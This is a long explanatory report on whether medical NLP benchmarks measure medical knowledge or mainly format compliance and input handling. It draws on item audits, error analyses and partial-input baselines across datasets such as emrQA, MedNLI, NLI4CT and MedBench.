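# Do medical NLP benchmarks measure medical knowledge, or the ability to follow formats and instructions?

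## What extraction and dialogue tasks ask of a model, and what is claimed about them

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure attached. In medical natural language processing (NLP), the tasks involve medical language and come with reference answers, and researchers use the benchmarks to compare language models. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others start from a text, such as a hospital record or a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and the model has to extract facts from it or contribute to it.

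Some researchers think that scores on extraction and dialogue tasks depend more on how well a model handles the supplied text and produces the required output than on what it knows about disease and treatment. They therefore think it is a mistake to read a high score as a sign that the model knows medicine.

### Three test items

The most familiar exam benchmark is MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). It consists of multiple-choice questions from professional medical board exams, 12,723 of them in English. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that MedQA was the most frequently used benchmark.

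A longer exam-style item from *CMB*, a Chinese medical benchmark (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), shows better what such questions demand. The case, taken from clinical teaching material, describes a 25-year-old man who lost about 40 cm of small intestine after a car accident. A year later surgeons removed a further stretch of dead bowel, from 60 cm below the upper end of the small intestine to about 25 cm short of its lower end. Since then he has had more than ten watery stools a day and has lost about 4 kg. The task is to give the diagnosis. The reference answer is short bowel syndrome in its acute phase, because less than 100 cm of intestine remains and the symptoms fit. The case does not name the syndrome, so answering requires knowing that it exists, roughly how little remaining bowel produces it, and what it looks like in a patient. It also requires adding 60 to 25, so even this question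 involves some careful reading.

*PromptCBLUE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a named entity recognition task, in which the model marks every mention of given types in a text. One prompt contains a single sentence, stating that the peripheral white blood cell count is often markedly raised, with a left nuclear shift. It then lists the permitted types: diseases, test items, hospital departments, body parts, microorganisms, clinical manifestations and drugs. The reference answer puts the white blood cell count under test items and an explicit "none" against diseases, departments, drugs and microorganisms. To answer correctly, the model has to recognise the count as a test, which takes a little medical vocabulary, copy the right words and write "none" for the empty categories, but it need not know what a raised count signifies.

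The dialogue item, also from PromptCBLUE, comes from an online consultation about a coughing baby. The doctor has already said that bronchitis is likely. In the current turn, the doctor advises a hospital visit for a chest X-ray and blood tests to rule out pneumonia, then treatment based on the results to control infection, ease the cough and reduce phlegm. The model must list the symptoms in this turn and mark each as present, absent or impossible to determine. The reference answer marks pneumonia as impossible to determine, and infection, cough and phlegm as present.

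That last answer is a little odd, because the doctor mentions infection only as something to treat depending on the test results. A careful physician might well have chosen "impossible to determine" for it too. To score full marks, a model has to match the annotators' convention, and medical training doesn't help much with that.

### Four abilities that one score mixes together

All three items draw on several abilities at once, in different proportions.

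This report uses "medical knowledge" broadly, to mean the facts and clinical judgment that a model brings to a task and that the supplied text does not state. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) splits it into knowledge recall (definitions, diagnostic criteria, disease mechanisms) and clinical reasoning, which includes weighing findings about a particular patient under uncertainty. The paper also counts tracking how a case develops over a narrative as clinical reasoning. That is better treated separately as input handling, which means finding, following and combining the relevant parts of a text or conversation, because a layperson with patience can do much of it.

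Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, including its rules about content, scope and form. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a recipe for building medical models, uses the phrase for carrying out requests under constraints such as task scope, formatting, earlier turns of the conversation and safety rules. Format compliance is the narrower part of instruction following that consists of producing an answer in a form the scorer can read. A model can comply with the format without following the instruction, for example by returning a correctly formatted list of drugs when the prompt asked for diseases.

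*Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) similarly sorts its benchmark's task categories by whether a model must recall facts from its training or retrieve them from the supplied context. Eight categories require recall, and three, including information extraction and summarization, require retrieval. But the paper also describes named entity recognition as hard for language models because it requires domain knowledge. A model may therefore need medical knowledge to identify the answer even when the words are in the text.

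### How CBLUE became PromptCBLUE

Format compliance was hardly an issue for the first generation of these tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) presented *CBLUE* as the first Chinese suite for biomedical language understanding. Its eight tasks included marking medical entities, extracting relations between them, mapping a doctor's wording of a diagnosis to a standard term, sorting clinical-trial criteria into 44 categories, and judging whether two patient questions mean the same thing. The team tested 11 language models of the BERT generation, which do not converse. For each task, they added an output layer to the model and trained it on examples. Such a layer picks from a fixed set of labels, so it has little opportunity to give an answer the scorer cannot read.

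Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the suite for chat models, which write free text. Graduate students in computer science wrote prompt templates for the tasks, ChatGPT rephrased each one ten times, and a panel of two medical experts and an NLP researcher vetted the results. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) count 18 tasks and 320 templates in *Overview of the PromptCBLUE Shared Task in CHIP2023*, a report on the open competition that followed. Each task has a prescribed layout for the answer. A script searches the model's reply for expected patterns and converts what it finds back into structured data, so a correct answer that the patterns miss gets no credit.

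The rewriting also changed what some tasks require. The standard list of diagnoses has more than 30,000 terms, too many to put in a prompt, so for the diagnosis-mapping task Zhu and colleagues give the model a short list of candidates to choose from. In about a fifth of cases the right term is not among the candidates, and the model should detect this. For the dialogue task with the coughing baby, they dropped the original's step of giving each symptom a standard name. Both changes probably reduce how much medical knowledge a model needs and make the score depend relatively more on reading and following the prompt.

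*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) still uses a similar approach, converting twelve Italian medical datasets into instructions and requiring every answer to be a string in JSON, a standard data format.

### The disagreement, and the claim in two forms

Two Chinese groups took opposite views of such suites in 2023. Wang and colleagues introduced CMB, which consists of 280,839 multiple-choice questions from qualification and other medical exams plus 74 worked clinical cases. To explain why it was needed, they described existing suites such as CBLUE as emphasizing language understanding tasks "that are not knowledge-intensive". They made the remark only in passing, in their introduction, but it is a plain statement of the sceptical position that finding out whether a model knows medicine requires giving it an exam.

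Zhu and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that too many benchmarks test what a model knows but not how it applies that knowledge across medical text-processing tasks. They added that widely used exam questions had leaked into training data, and that a system that summarizes consultations saves doctors time whether or not it could pass a licensing exam.

These positions are partly compatible, because a task can be useful and involve applying medical knowledge while needing only a small amount of it. Zhu and colleagues themselves concluded from their results that general language understanding and generation play "an equally important role" on PromptCBLUE alongside medical knowledge. Some more recent benchmarks report the abilities separately, which avoids the dispute. *MLB* (2026), for example, scores medical knowledge questions as one dimension and the extraction of structured information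 from records as another.

The sceptical claim itself comes in two strengths, and people slide between them easily.

- **Weak form:** format and input handling move scores noticeably. Reword the instruction, change the required layout or scatter the facts over a longer conversation, and the score changes although the medicine has not.
- **Strong form:** format and input handling explain most of the differences between models. A model ranks high mainly because it reads and complies well, and only to a small extent because it knows more medicine.

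Evidence for the weak form is easy to mistake for evidence for the strong one. Suppose a stricter output rule lowers every model's score by ten points. The weak form is then true, but the ranking is unchanged and still reflects whatever separated the models before. To support the strong form, an experiment has to show that models gain or lose different amounts, and that these differences are large compared with the gaps on the leaderboard.

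Showing that a task requires medical knowledge does not refute the strong form. If every model on the leaderboard can identify a white cell count as a test, that knowledge is necessary for the task but does not explain the differences in their scores.

### How the scoring rules let form into the score

Extraction tasks usually report span F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the returned text spans that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference spans that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

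F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a sentence with four reference mentions, a model might return two spans that match exactly and one with a wrong boundary, and miss the fourth mention. Exact matching counts the span with the wrong boundary as an error, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57. Lenient matching accepts a span of the right type if it overlaps the reference, so the same output has a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/4, and an F1 of 0.86.

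Exact matching counts the misplaced boundary twice, once as a wrong answer and once as a missed mention. If the model had left that span out, its precision would have been 2/2 and its F1 0.67, so a near miss scores worse than no answer. PromptCBLUE uses exact matching and credits an item only if every part of it, such as the mention and its type, is right. In one of the errors that Zhu and colleagues print, the reference mention was "scratching the rash" and the model returned "rash". This does not look like ignorance of dermatology, though how common such errors are on real datasets is an empirical question.

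For tasks with a single answer per question, form enters differently. Suppose a test has N questions, the scorer can read V of the model's answers, and C of those are correct. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score is C/N, which factors into two parts:

score = (V/N) × (C/V) = share of valid outputs × accuracy among valid outputs

A model with 70% valid outputs and 90% accuracy among them scores 0.63. A model whose outputs are all valid and 66% correct scores 0.66 and ranks higher, although 34% of its valid outputs are wrong, compared with 10% for the first model.

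Real models produce gaps like this, and larger ones. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Meditron-7B, a model with extra training on medical text but no instruction tuning (training on instructions paired with good responses), failed to give a usable answer to as many as 99% of the questions on one benchmark. Its score there could therefore not exceed 0.01, whatever its medical knowledge. In early trials of *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues found that their grader was failing models that had picked the right option but written it in an unexpected way. Small models and medically fine-tuned ones did this most, though even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt called for a brief answer. The team then adopted a grader that accepts the letter, the text of the option,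 or both. This raises the share of valid outputs without making any model more knowledgeable, and it helps some models more than others, which is the kind of unequal effect the strong form requires.

Accuracy among valid outputs doesn't measure knowledge alone, since it still depends on how well the model handles the input. It is also inflated when a model breaks format mainly on hard questions, because those questions are left out. The factoring is harder to apply to span F1, where a single reply may contain ten mentions and be only partly readable.

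### Construct validity

Psychologists have long dealt with this sort of problem, because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability, or "construct", it is said to measure. Alaa and colleagues trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and later to Samuel Messick, who treated all other kinds of validity as part of it. They say a test has construct validity if differences in scores come mainly from differences in the construct, and they propose checking this for medical benchmarks against real hospital records.

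In educational testing, construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from something other than what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English produces it among pupils who are still learning the language, since some of them lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In these terms, the strong form of the claim is that most of the variance between models' scores on extraction and dialogue benchmarks is irrelevant to medical knowledge.

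Whether a benchmark score is valid depends on what it is meant to measure. CBLUE has "language understanding" in its full name, and Zhu and colleagues list instruction following among the abilities that PromptCBLUE evaluates. Given those aims, it is fair for a model to lose points for ignoring the prompt. It is a problem, though, to cite the same score as evidence of medical knowledge. Input handling is harder to classify, because overlooking a line in the chart makes a doctor worse at her job, however much medicine she knows.

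## Item-by-item checks of what the tasks require

The most direct way to find out how much medical knowledge a benchmark requires is to read its questions. Some researchers have gone through the questions one at a time and asked what a reader would need to know. Others have looked for the causes of models' wrong answers. Because this work is slow, the samples are small, often 50 or 100 items. The findings vary considerably between benchmarks, largely because their items were built differently.

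### Questions that contain part of their answer

The most thorough audit of this kind is of emrQA, a dataset of more than a million questions about hospital notes, which Anusri Pampari and colleagues released in 2018. Paying doctors to write that many questions would have cost too much, so the team generated them from templates. Experts wrote each template with an empty slot, such as one asking whether the patient has ever been on a certain drug. A program filled the slot with a drug that earlier annotators had marked in a note and took the surrounding line as the answer. The model receives the note and the question and must return the right stretch of text.

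Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, pointed out that with this procedure, the answer to a question about Flagyl contains the word "Flagyl". They sampled 50 question-answer pairs from each of the two parts that make up most of the dataset. In the Medication part, 96% of the answers contained the question's key phrase, and in the Relation part all of them did. A model can therefore do much of the task by searching the note for a word, without knowing that Flagyl is an antibiotic. It can't do the whole task this way, because a drug may appear several times in a note of about a thousand words, and only one mention may give the dose or the reason for prescribing it. But choosing between mentions is mostly input handling.

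The team then ran DocReader, a model built to answer questions from Wikipedia, and read 50 of its errors from each part. In 72 of the 100 cases, DocReader had returned the key information, but its answer started or ended in a different place from the reference answer. In another 18, the dataset was at fault: the question was ambiguous, the reference was wrong, or the model had found a correct answer that the reference did not list. Only two errors may have come from a lack of medical knowledge. One was on a question about a patient's treatment for CAD (coronary artery disease). The reference answer was a fragment recording a CABG (a bypass operation). DocReader instead chose a sentence about stopping an antibiotic "after 14 days of treatment", a mistake that someone who knew what a CABG is would be unlikely to make.

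I don't think the 2% figure conflicts with Pampari and colleagues' claim that 39% of the questions needed domain knowledge, because the 2% is a share of errors rather than of questions.

Suppose that 390 of 1,000 questions require a medical fact and the model knows all of those facts. None of its errors will come from missing knowledge, even though it needed knowledge for 390 answers. Yue and colleagues allow for this when they offer two explanations for the low figure, the medical facts that neural models learn from their training text and the shared key phrases. Counting errors cannot distinguish between these explanations. The key-phrase count is better evidence because it describes the questions rather than one model's failures.

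Other results in the audit also suggest that the test is easy and repetitive. Its two parts use only 80 and 139 templates. DocReader did about as well after training on 20% of the Medication questions, or 5% of the Relation questions, as after training on all of them. Three BERT models, two of which had extra biomedical or clinical training, did not beat DocReader on either part.

Models also had little room to improve on the Medication questions. Medical experts' own answers to a sample of these questions scored an F1 of only 75 against the reference answers, compared with about 70 for DocReader on the test set. Many notes in the Medication part break sentences across lines, so the reference answers are often fragments that no sensible reader would choose. More medical knowledge would not have recovered the 25 points the experts lost this way.

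To test DocReader without the shared phrases, Yue and colleagues replaced medical terms in the Relation test questions with synonyms from UMLS, a large medical thesaurus and database. "Flagyl" might become "metronidazole", for instance. Adding a module that gave DocReader information from UMLS about the terms in the question and the note raised F1 on the altered questions by about 5 points. So knowledge begins to matter once matching words no longer works, although the comparison somewhat favours the module, since UMLS supplied both the synonyms and the module's knowledge. The knowledge involved is also fairly modest, consisting largely of knowing that two names refer to the same thing.

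Finally, medical experts wrote 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. DocReader's F1 fell from 95 on the original Relation test to 53 on the new questions. ClinicalBERT, which has extra training on clinical notes, fell from 93 to 60. DocReader scored 72 on the 12 questions that reused an old template, 57 on the 21 that paraphrased old questions, and 35 on the 17 that asked something new. A paraphrase needs roughly the same medical knowledge as the original, so the fall from 72 to 57 suggests that DocReader had learned the templates' wording, though the groups are too small to be sure.

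### Case reports, with an expert and a novice reader

In *CliCR*, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) reached a conclusion that seems almost the opposite. They collected nearly 12,000 reports from BMJ Case Reports, a journal whose articles list "learning points". They blanked out a medical term in a learning point and asked the reader to fill the gap using the rest of the report. Learning points usually paraphrase the report, and they removed those that repeated it word for word, so matching words helps less than in emrQA.

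They labelled 100 of these queries with the skills each required, from a list of 13, and found an average of 2.85 skills per query. The most common were "bridging", which they describe as inference from background domain knowledge, and "object tracking", which means keeping several listed things distinct.

In a bridging example, the report describes a patient who received prednisolone and cyclophosphamide. The query is a recommendation to combine a blank with glucocorticoids, and anyone who knows that prednisolone is a glucocorticoid can fill in cyclophosphamide. In an object-tracking example, a patient has taken an overdose rectally, and the query lists removing the drug, then a blank, then whole bowel irrigation. The report describes a phosphate enema, followed by irrigation if the enema fails, so a careful layperson could fill in the blank.

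The labels should be treated with some caution. The appendix defines bridging as inference "through grammatical and lexical knowledge" and mentions synonyms and idioms, so the category probably includes some ordinary command of English. The authors also found the labelling difficult, because bridging overlaps with working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to. About 16% of the queries were unanswerable.

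Their comparison of two human readers is more informative. A person with medical and linguistic training scored an F1 of 53.7 on the 100 queries, and a linguist with little or no medical knowledge scored 45.1. Most of the expert's advantage came from the bridging queries, where the gap was 10 points, so medical knowledge helped where the labels suggested it would. Still, the linguist achieved 84% of the expert's score.

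The best model scored 33.9 on the test set, about 20 points below the expert and 11 below the novice. More than half of the gap between the model and the expert could therefore be closed without medical training. The exact proportions don't mean much, because only one expert and one novice were tested, on a small sample from a different part of the dataset. But even when a task often requires medical knowledge, as CliCR apparently does, models can fail at it mainly for other reasons.

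The requirements can differ even between the language versions of one benchmark. *MedErrBench* (2026) tests whether models can find and correct errors in medical text. According to its labels, 91% of the English items require combining several clinical elements, while 61.4% of the Arabic items require only factual recall. A difference between a model's English and Arabic scores may therefore reflect what the items require as well as how well the model handles each language.

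### Names that the model has already seen

For named entity recognition, researchers can check part of what a task requires, without having to judge which skills it tests, by looking up whether the answer was in the training data. Kim and Kang (2021) did this in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* for two collections of biomedical articles, NCBI-disease and BC5CDR, which together provide two tests of disease names and one of chemical names. They sorted the test mentions into those that also appear in the training data, new synonyms for concepts that appear there, and mentions of new concepts.

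Between 62% and 65% of the mentions in each test had appeared in training. The study compared neural models with a simple word list, which marked any text that matched a mention in the training set. For diseases in BC5CDR, recall (the percentage of reference mentions found) was as follows:

| Type of mention | Share of test mentions | Word list | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 62.3% | 96.7 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
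| New synonym | 22.6% | 0.0 | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| New concept | 15.1% | 0.0 | 63.4 | 73.7 |

The word list beats both neural models on familiar mentions. Well over half of this test therefore requires only remembering the training labels, and a model can score high overall while doing much worse on unfamiliar names.

By contrast, the comparison between the two neural models counts against the strong form of the sceptical claim, at least here, since they differ mainly in how well they recognise unfamiliar medical terms. BERT learned from general text, and BioBERT is BERT with further training on biomedical articles. BioBERT's recall is about 2 points higher on familiar mentions and more than 10 points higher on new ones. When each gap is weighted by its share of the mentions, names that were not in the training set account for roughly four-fifths of BioBERT's lead. Both models choose from fixed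 labels, however, so format compliance could not separate them as it can separate chat models.

Much of BioBERT's skill with new names may not be medical knowledge either. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences that mention COVID-19, a name that did not exist when the training sets were made. BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions after training on NCBI-disease, but only 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. When they shortened the name to "COVID" and changed nothing else in the sentences, these figures rose to 85.8% and 55.1%.

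BioBERT evidently relied a good deal on what disease names usually look like. BC5CDR contains many chemical names such as "MK-486", which may have made "COVID-19" look like another chemical. A doctor who had never heard of COVID-19 would have recognised it as a disease from a phrase like "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia".

The authors also examined 100 of BioBERT's errors on new synonyms and concepts in BC5CDR, and attributed 36 of them to word statistics in the training set. For example, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a disease name in training, so the model left "acute" out of "acute encephalopathy". Such errors come from the particular examples used in training, although they look like gaps in medical vocabulary.

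### Wrong, missing and misplaced disease names

Chat models usually get no training on the test's own labels. In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 13B on NCBI-disease, with zero or one worked example in the prompt. They sorted the results into correct entities, wrong entities, missing entities and boundary issues, where the model finds the right entity but marks a different stretch of text. The chat models got at most 512 of the 960 mentions right.

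The study's most detailed counts (111 wrong entities, 97 missing and 269 with boundary issues) are for a BioBERT model trained on the task, which the authors used for comparison, not for a chat model. BioBERT got 863 mentions right. These and the 97 missing mentions already add up to 960, and the 111 wrong entities are about what the model's reported F1 of 0.892 implies. Chen and colleagues do not explain how the 269 boundary issues fit with these figures, so the counts do not reliably show that most of BioBERT's errors concern boundaries.

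For LLaMA 2, they report 148 correct and 812 missing entities without an example, and 449 correct and 511 missing with one. Both pairs also total 960, so "missing" seems to cover every mention that the model did not return exactly right, possibly including those with misplaced boundaries. The 812 may therefore include diseases that LLaMA 2 did recognise. Adding one example tripled the number of correct answers, although a single example can hardly teach a model much about disease.

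GPT-4 had the fewest wrong entities, and its other errors were much like GPT-3.5's. Its higher F1 without examples in the prompt (0.58 against 0.41) seems to come largely from returning fewer terms that the annotators did not count as diseases. GPT-4 may have known better what a disease is or followed the prompt's definition more closely, and the error counts are compatible with both explanations.

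Chen and colleagues also checked other tasks for answers in the wrong form. When given no example, LLaMA 2 answered in the wrong form on 14% of the items in ChemProt, which asks how a chemical and a protein are related, and on 32% of the MedQA exam questions. In one ChemProt case, a GPT model answered "SUBSTRATE" where the task required the code "CPR:9", which probably stands for that relation. A strict scoring script would have marked this wrong. Chen and colleagues read such replies by hand and gave credit where they could, so the models would have scored lower under automatic scoring.

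### Eight error categories in MedBench

The largest count of errors comes from MedBench, a Chinese benchmark that covers medical knowledge, language understanding, text generation, complex reasoning, and safety and ethics. *Benchmarking Chinese Medical LLMs* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the ten leading models on it between June and December 2024. Three experts agreed on a label for each incorrect answer to the open questions. That paper reports the errors as percentages, and the same team's *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) gives the counts, which total 11,909.

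| Category | What the label means | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | The answer leaves out points on the marking list | 39.7% |
| Causal reasoning deficiency | The answer infers too much or too little | 17.1% |
| Hallucination | The answer contains claims that are untrue or absent from the question | 16.1% |
| Format mismatch | The answer is not in the required format | 11.0% |
| Contextual inconsistency | The answer contradicts itself or is irrelevant | } |
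| Unanswered | The model gives no answer | } 16.2% together |
| Output error | The answer is completely wrong | } |
| Deficiency in medical language generation | The answer uses everyday words instead of clinical terms | } |

The 11% figure for format mismatch is only weak evidence against the sceptics, because the printed examples show that the other labels reveal little about causes. In one example labelled as an omission, the model gave a long and mostly sensible list of symptoms of intestinal tuberculosis but left out anaemia, which was on the marking list. The model may have lacked the information that anaemia is a symptom, or it may have had that information and left anaemia out as less important.

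The example of a hallucination looks like an omission by the study's own definitions. The model had to define granulocyte deficiency, and the marking list requires the threshold for the neutrophil count. The model described the condition at length but did not give the threshold.

Even the example of a format mismatch involves medical content. In a named entity recognition task, the reference answer lists fragile X syndrome as a disease and a mutation in the FMR-1 gene under "symptoms and signs". The model got the disease right, left out the quotation marks shown in the prompt's template, and put the gene into a new category called "gene". Adding a category broke the rules, but a geneticist might well prefer the model's answer.

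The authors concede that their labels are partly subjective, especially where categories overlap. The counts in the 2026 article are also inconsistent. It gives 3,703 as both the number of responses to medical knowledge questions, with an accuracy of 0.86, and the number of errors on those questions. The percentages match those in the earlier version, but it is unclear exactly what they are percentages of.

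The marking scheme probably affects the mix of errors too. In complex reasoning, 96.3% of errors are omissions. Graders scored open answers by how many listed points they covered, so a wrong diagnosis, a forgotten symptom and an answer that stops too early can all be recorded as missing points.

### Labels and causes

Labels that describe what is wrong with an answer are easily mistaken for explanations of why the model went wrong, as in *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, scoring each answer against criteria drawn from physicians' replies. In their error analysis, they attribute 35–48% of failures to not adapting medical knowledge to the particular patient, and they identify this, "not factual knowledge", as the main bottleneck.

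Yet the same authors report that giving models retrieved medical information recovers much of the lost performance, which they take as confirmation that the failures "stem from knowledge gaps rather than innate reasoning deficits". These two conclusions are hard to reconcile if the labels identify causes. They are easier to reconcile if a model that lacks a specific fact, such as how a drug's dose changes in kidney disease, falls back on general advice. A grader would then label an answer that ignores the patient's kidney disease as a failure to use the context, although the missing fact caused the error.

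## Baselines that lack the source text or the medical knowledge

Researchers can withhold part of the input or the relevant medical knowledge and measure how much of the score remains, instead of judging why a model went wrong. A partial-input baseline is a model given only part of each test item, such as a question without the clinical note it refers to. A knowledge-free baseline is given the whole item but lacks the relevant medical knowledge, either because it is a person with no medical training or because the item is about something invented.

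If a system without the source text or medical knowledge scores well, the benchmark does not require whichever is missing, at least for that part of the score. A low score is harder to interpret. The missing text or knowledge may matter, but removing it may also have damaged something else, such as by leaving a question that no longer makes sense. The baseline may also be too crude to use the information it still has.

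A high score from a baseline that lacks the source text or the medical knowledge shows that a model can get the answers without that text or knowledge. It does not show that other models get their answers that way, although people sometimes infer this.

### Judging statements without the patient's history

Partial-input baselines are well established in natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, argued that the answer should depend on both texts. They trained a model on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets, none of them clinical, and on six it clearly beat always giving the most common label.

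The gap was widest on SNLI, for which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to go with photo captions. Always choosing the most common label gave 34.3% accuracy, the hypothesis-only model reached 69.0%, and the best full model of the time reached 89.3%. The hypothesis-only model, which never saw a caption, therefore achieved 35 of the 55 percentage points that the best model gained over always choosing the most common label.

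MedNLI is a clinical dataset of the same kind. Its premises come from the medical histories of intensive-care patients, and for each one a doctor wrote a statement that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The three labels are equally common, so guessing gets a third of them right. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained fastText, a simple word-based classifier, to label the statements without their premises. It got 62.6% of the test items right. It did best on contradictions, recognising 345 of 474, and worst on entailments, with 255 of 474.

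To explain this, they looked for words that appear more often under one label than the others. False statements tend to describe good health, such as a normal heart rhythm or no history of cancer. Statements that might be true often mention common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking. True statements tend to restate something in the history more generally, for example by replacing "clindamycin" with "antibiotic".

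No single word accounts for much of the score. Even the most telling terms each occur in fewer than one in 200 of the statements with their label, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues. Broader patterns are more informative. Herlihy and Rudinger used a medical vocabulary to pick out the pairs in which the statement denies the patient's problem or reports a normal finding, and 83.8% of these were contradictions. Where the statement offered a likely cause of the patient's condition, 57.8% were neutral. The pattern was much weaker where the statement restated something more generally, with 45.2% entailments.

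They then split the dataset with a filtering algorithm that repeatedly trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the data and sets aside the items they usually get right. On the difficult items that remained, the statement-only classifier's score fell to about 40%, against 37% for always giving the most common label. Some of this fall is expected, because the algorithm selects items that simple classifiers get wrong. Still, the near-chance result suggests the filter removed most of the cues this classifier had been using.

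When the same type of classifier also received the medical history, its score on the full test set fell from 63% to 51%. The history was probably noise to fastText, which more or less pools the words in its input. Each history appears once with every label, so its words don't predict the label by themselves and help only a model that can relate them to the statement. The 51% therefore reflects the limits of the classifier and doesn't show how much a better model would gain from the history.

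### Whether the classifier was using medical knowledge

Poliak and colleagues raise the objection to their own method that a model without the premise may still be drawing on background knowledge. One of their datasets includes the statement that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. A reader who accepts this without seeing a premise knows some biology, and it would be odd to call that cheating. The researchers are more worried about models that have only learned statistical quirks of the dataset.

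The objection is partly valid for MedNLI. Intensive-care patients often have abnormal results. Knowing this is a kind of clinical knowledge, and a doctor who had not read the history might also use it to doubt a statement that the patient's creatinine (a measure of kidney function) was normal.

Medical knowledge explains the other clues much less well. Nothing in medicine makes a statement about smoking "maybe true" rather than definitely true. Such statements are often neutral because doctors who had to write something that might be true tended to write a plausible cause of the patient's illness. The classifier could learn this habit from more than 11,000 labelled training examples. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the statements alone to doctors who had never seen MedNLI's labels. Any score above the one-third expected from guessing would come from background knowledge.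 If the classifier still did better than the doctors, its extra points would probably come from the annotators' habits.

MedNLI doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The part of the score that comes from habits of phrasing requires little medical knowledge, as the sceptics would expect. But it doesn't require handling the patient's history either, and the sceptics think models score well because they handle the supplied text well. As with the emrQA questions that contain part of their own answers, some of the score may reflect how the dataset was made more than any ability worth measuring.

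### Judging statements about clinical trials

Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent such shortcuts in *NLI4CT*. It contains 2,400 statements about reports of breast cancer trials, and a model must decide whether each statement follows from the report or contradicts it. Specialists wrote a true statement and then turned it into a false one, keeping its style and length. In the training set, the 15 most common words were the same for true and false statements.

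The team nevertheless trained BERT on the statements alone and got these results on the test set:

| System | What it sees | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Statement only | 0.626 | 0.606 |
| BERT | Statement and report | 0.528 | 0.550 |
| BioBERT | Statement and report | 0.644 | 0.638 |

Statement-only BERT beats the BERT model that also had the report, which suggests that the statements contain usable clues. But its F1 is lower than that of a system that gives the same answer every time, which suggests the opposite. Jullien and colleagues draw both conclusions within a few paragraphs, writing that the models "exclusively rely on the presence of superficial statistical artefacts" and then that the dataset contains minimal artefacts of this kind.

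The F1 comparison is misleading. Although the paper calls its measure macro F1, which averages over both labels, the printed figures match an F1 for the entailment label alone. A system that always answers "entailment" has a recall of 1 and, because half of its answers are right, a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. Its true macro F1 would be only 0.33. None of the full-input models in the main results, including BioBERT, reaches 0.66 either, so by this standard they would all be worse than a system that always answers "entailment".

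Accuracy is a fairer guide because the labels are balanced. Statement-only BERT is right 60.6% of the time, about 10 points above chance, which is unlikely to be luck on 500 test items. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the paper seems to report the saved version of the model that scored best on the test set. The statements probably contain some clues to the correct labels, though far fewer than those in MedNLI.

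The comparison with full-input BERT shows that this model got no benefit from the reports, but not that the reports are unnecessary. Many inputs were longer than the 512 tokens (words or parts of words) that BERT can read, and the model did poorly even on its training examples. Three volunteers who reclassified 100 test items agreed with the reference labels 85% of the time on average, so a model that reads the reports better could score much higher.

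BioBERT's accuracy is only about 3 points higher than statement-only BERT's. BioBERT may have relied on the same clues, but two models can also get similar scores by answering different questions correctly. To find out, one would have to check whether BioBERT succeeds mainly on the items that the statement-only model also gets right.

Jullien and colleagues also ran the opposite ablation, removing everything from the reports except the facts that support the label, so that the models no longer had to find them. The best F1 rose only to 0.667, but it should have risen much more if finding the evidence had been the main difficulty. For these older models, the difficulty seems to have been drawing conclusions from the evidence, which often required arithmetic as well as an understanding of medical terms.

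### Lay workers marking disease names

A hypothesis-only model lacks the source text, but it is often unclear how much medical knowledge it has. Testing the sceptical claim requires someone who can read the text well but knows little medicine. Šuster and Daelemans' linguist was one such reader. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, tried the same thing with 145 people on an extraction task.

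They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small, low-paid jobs, to highlight diseases, groups of diseases and symptoms in 593 abstracts from NCBI-disease, the collection of biomedical articles that Kim and Kang later used. The workers received seven rules with animated examples, all about what to highlight. One rule was to mark the longest specific phrase, so "insulin-dependent diabetes mellitus" rather than just "diabetes". Others were to mark "Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy" as a single phrase, to mark every repetition, and to leave out gene names, even when a gene shares its name with a disease.

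Workers first had to get 80% on a true-or-false test about the rules. They then marked four practice abstracts, and after each one they saw which mentions they had missed or wrongly highlighted. Later, about a tenth of the abstracts came with the same feedback. Each abstract went to 15 workers at 6 cents apiece, and a phrase counted if enough of them highlighted exactly the same words.

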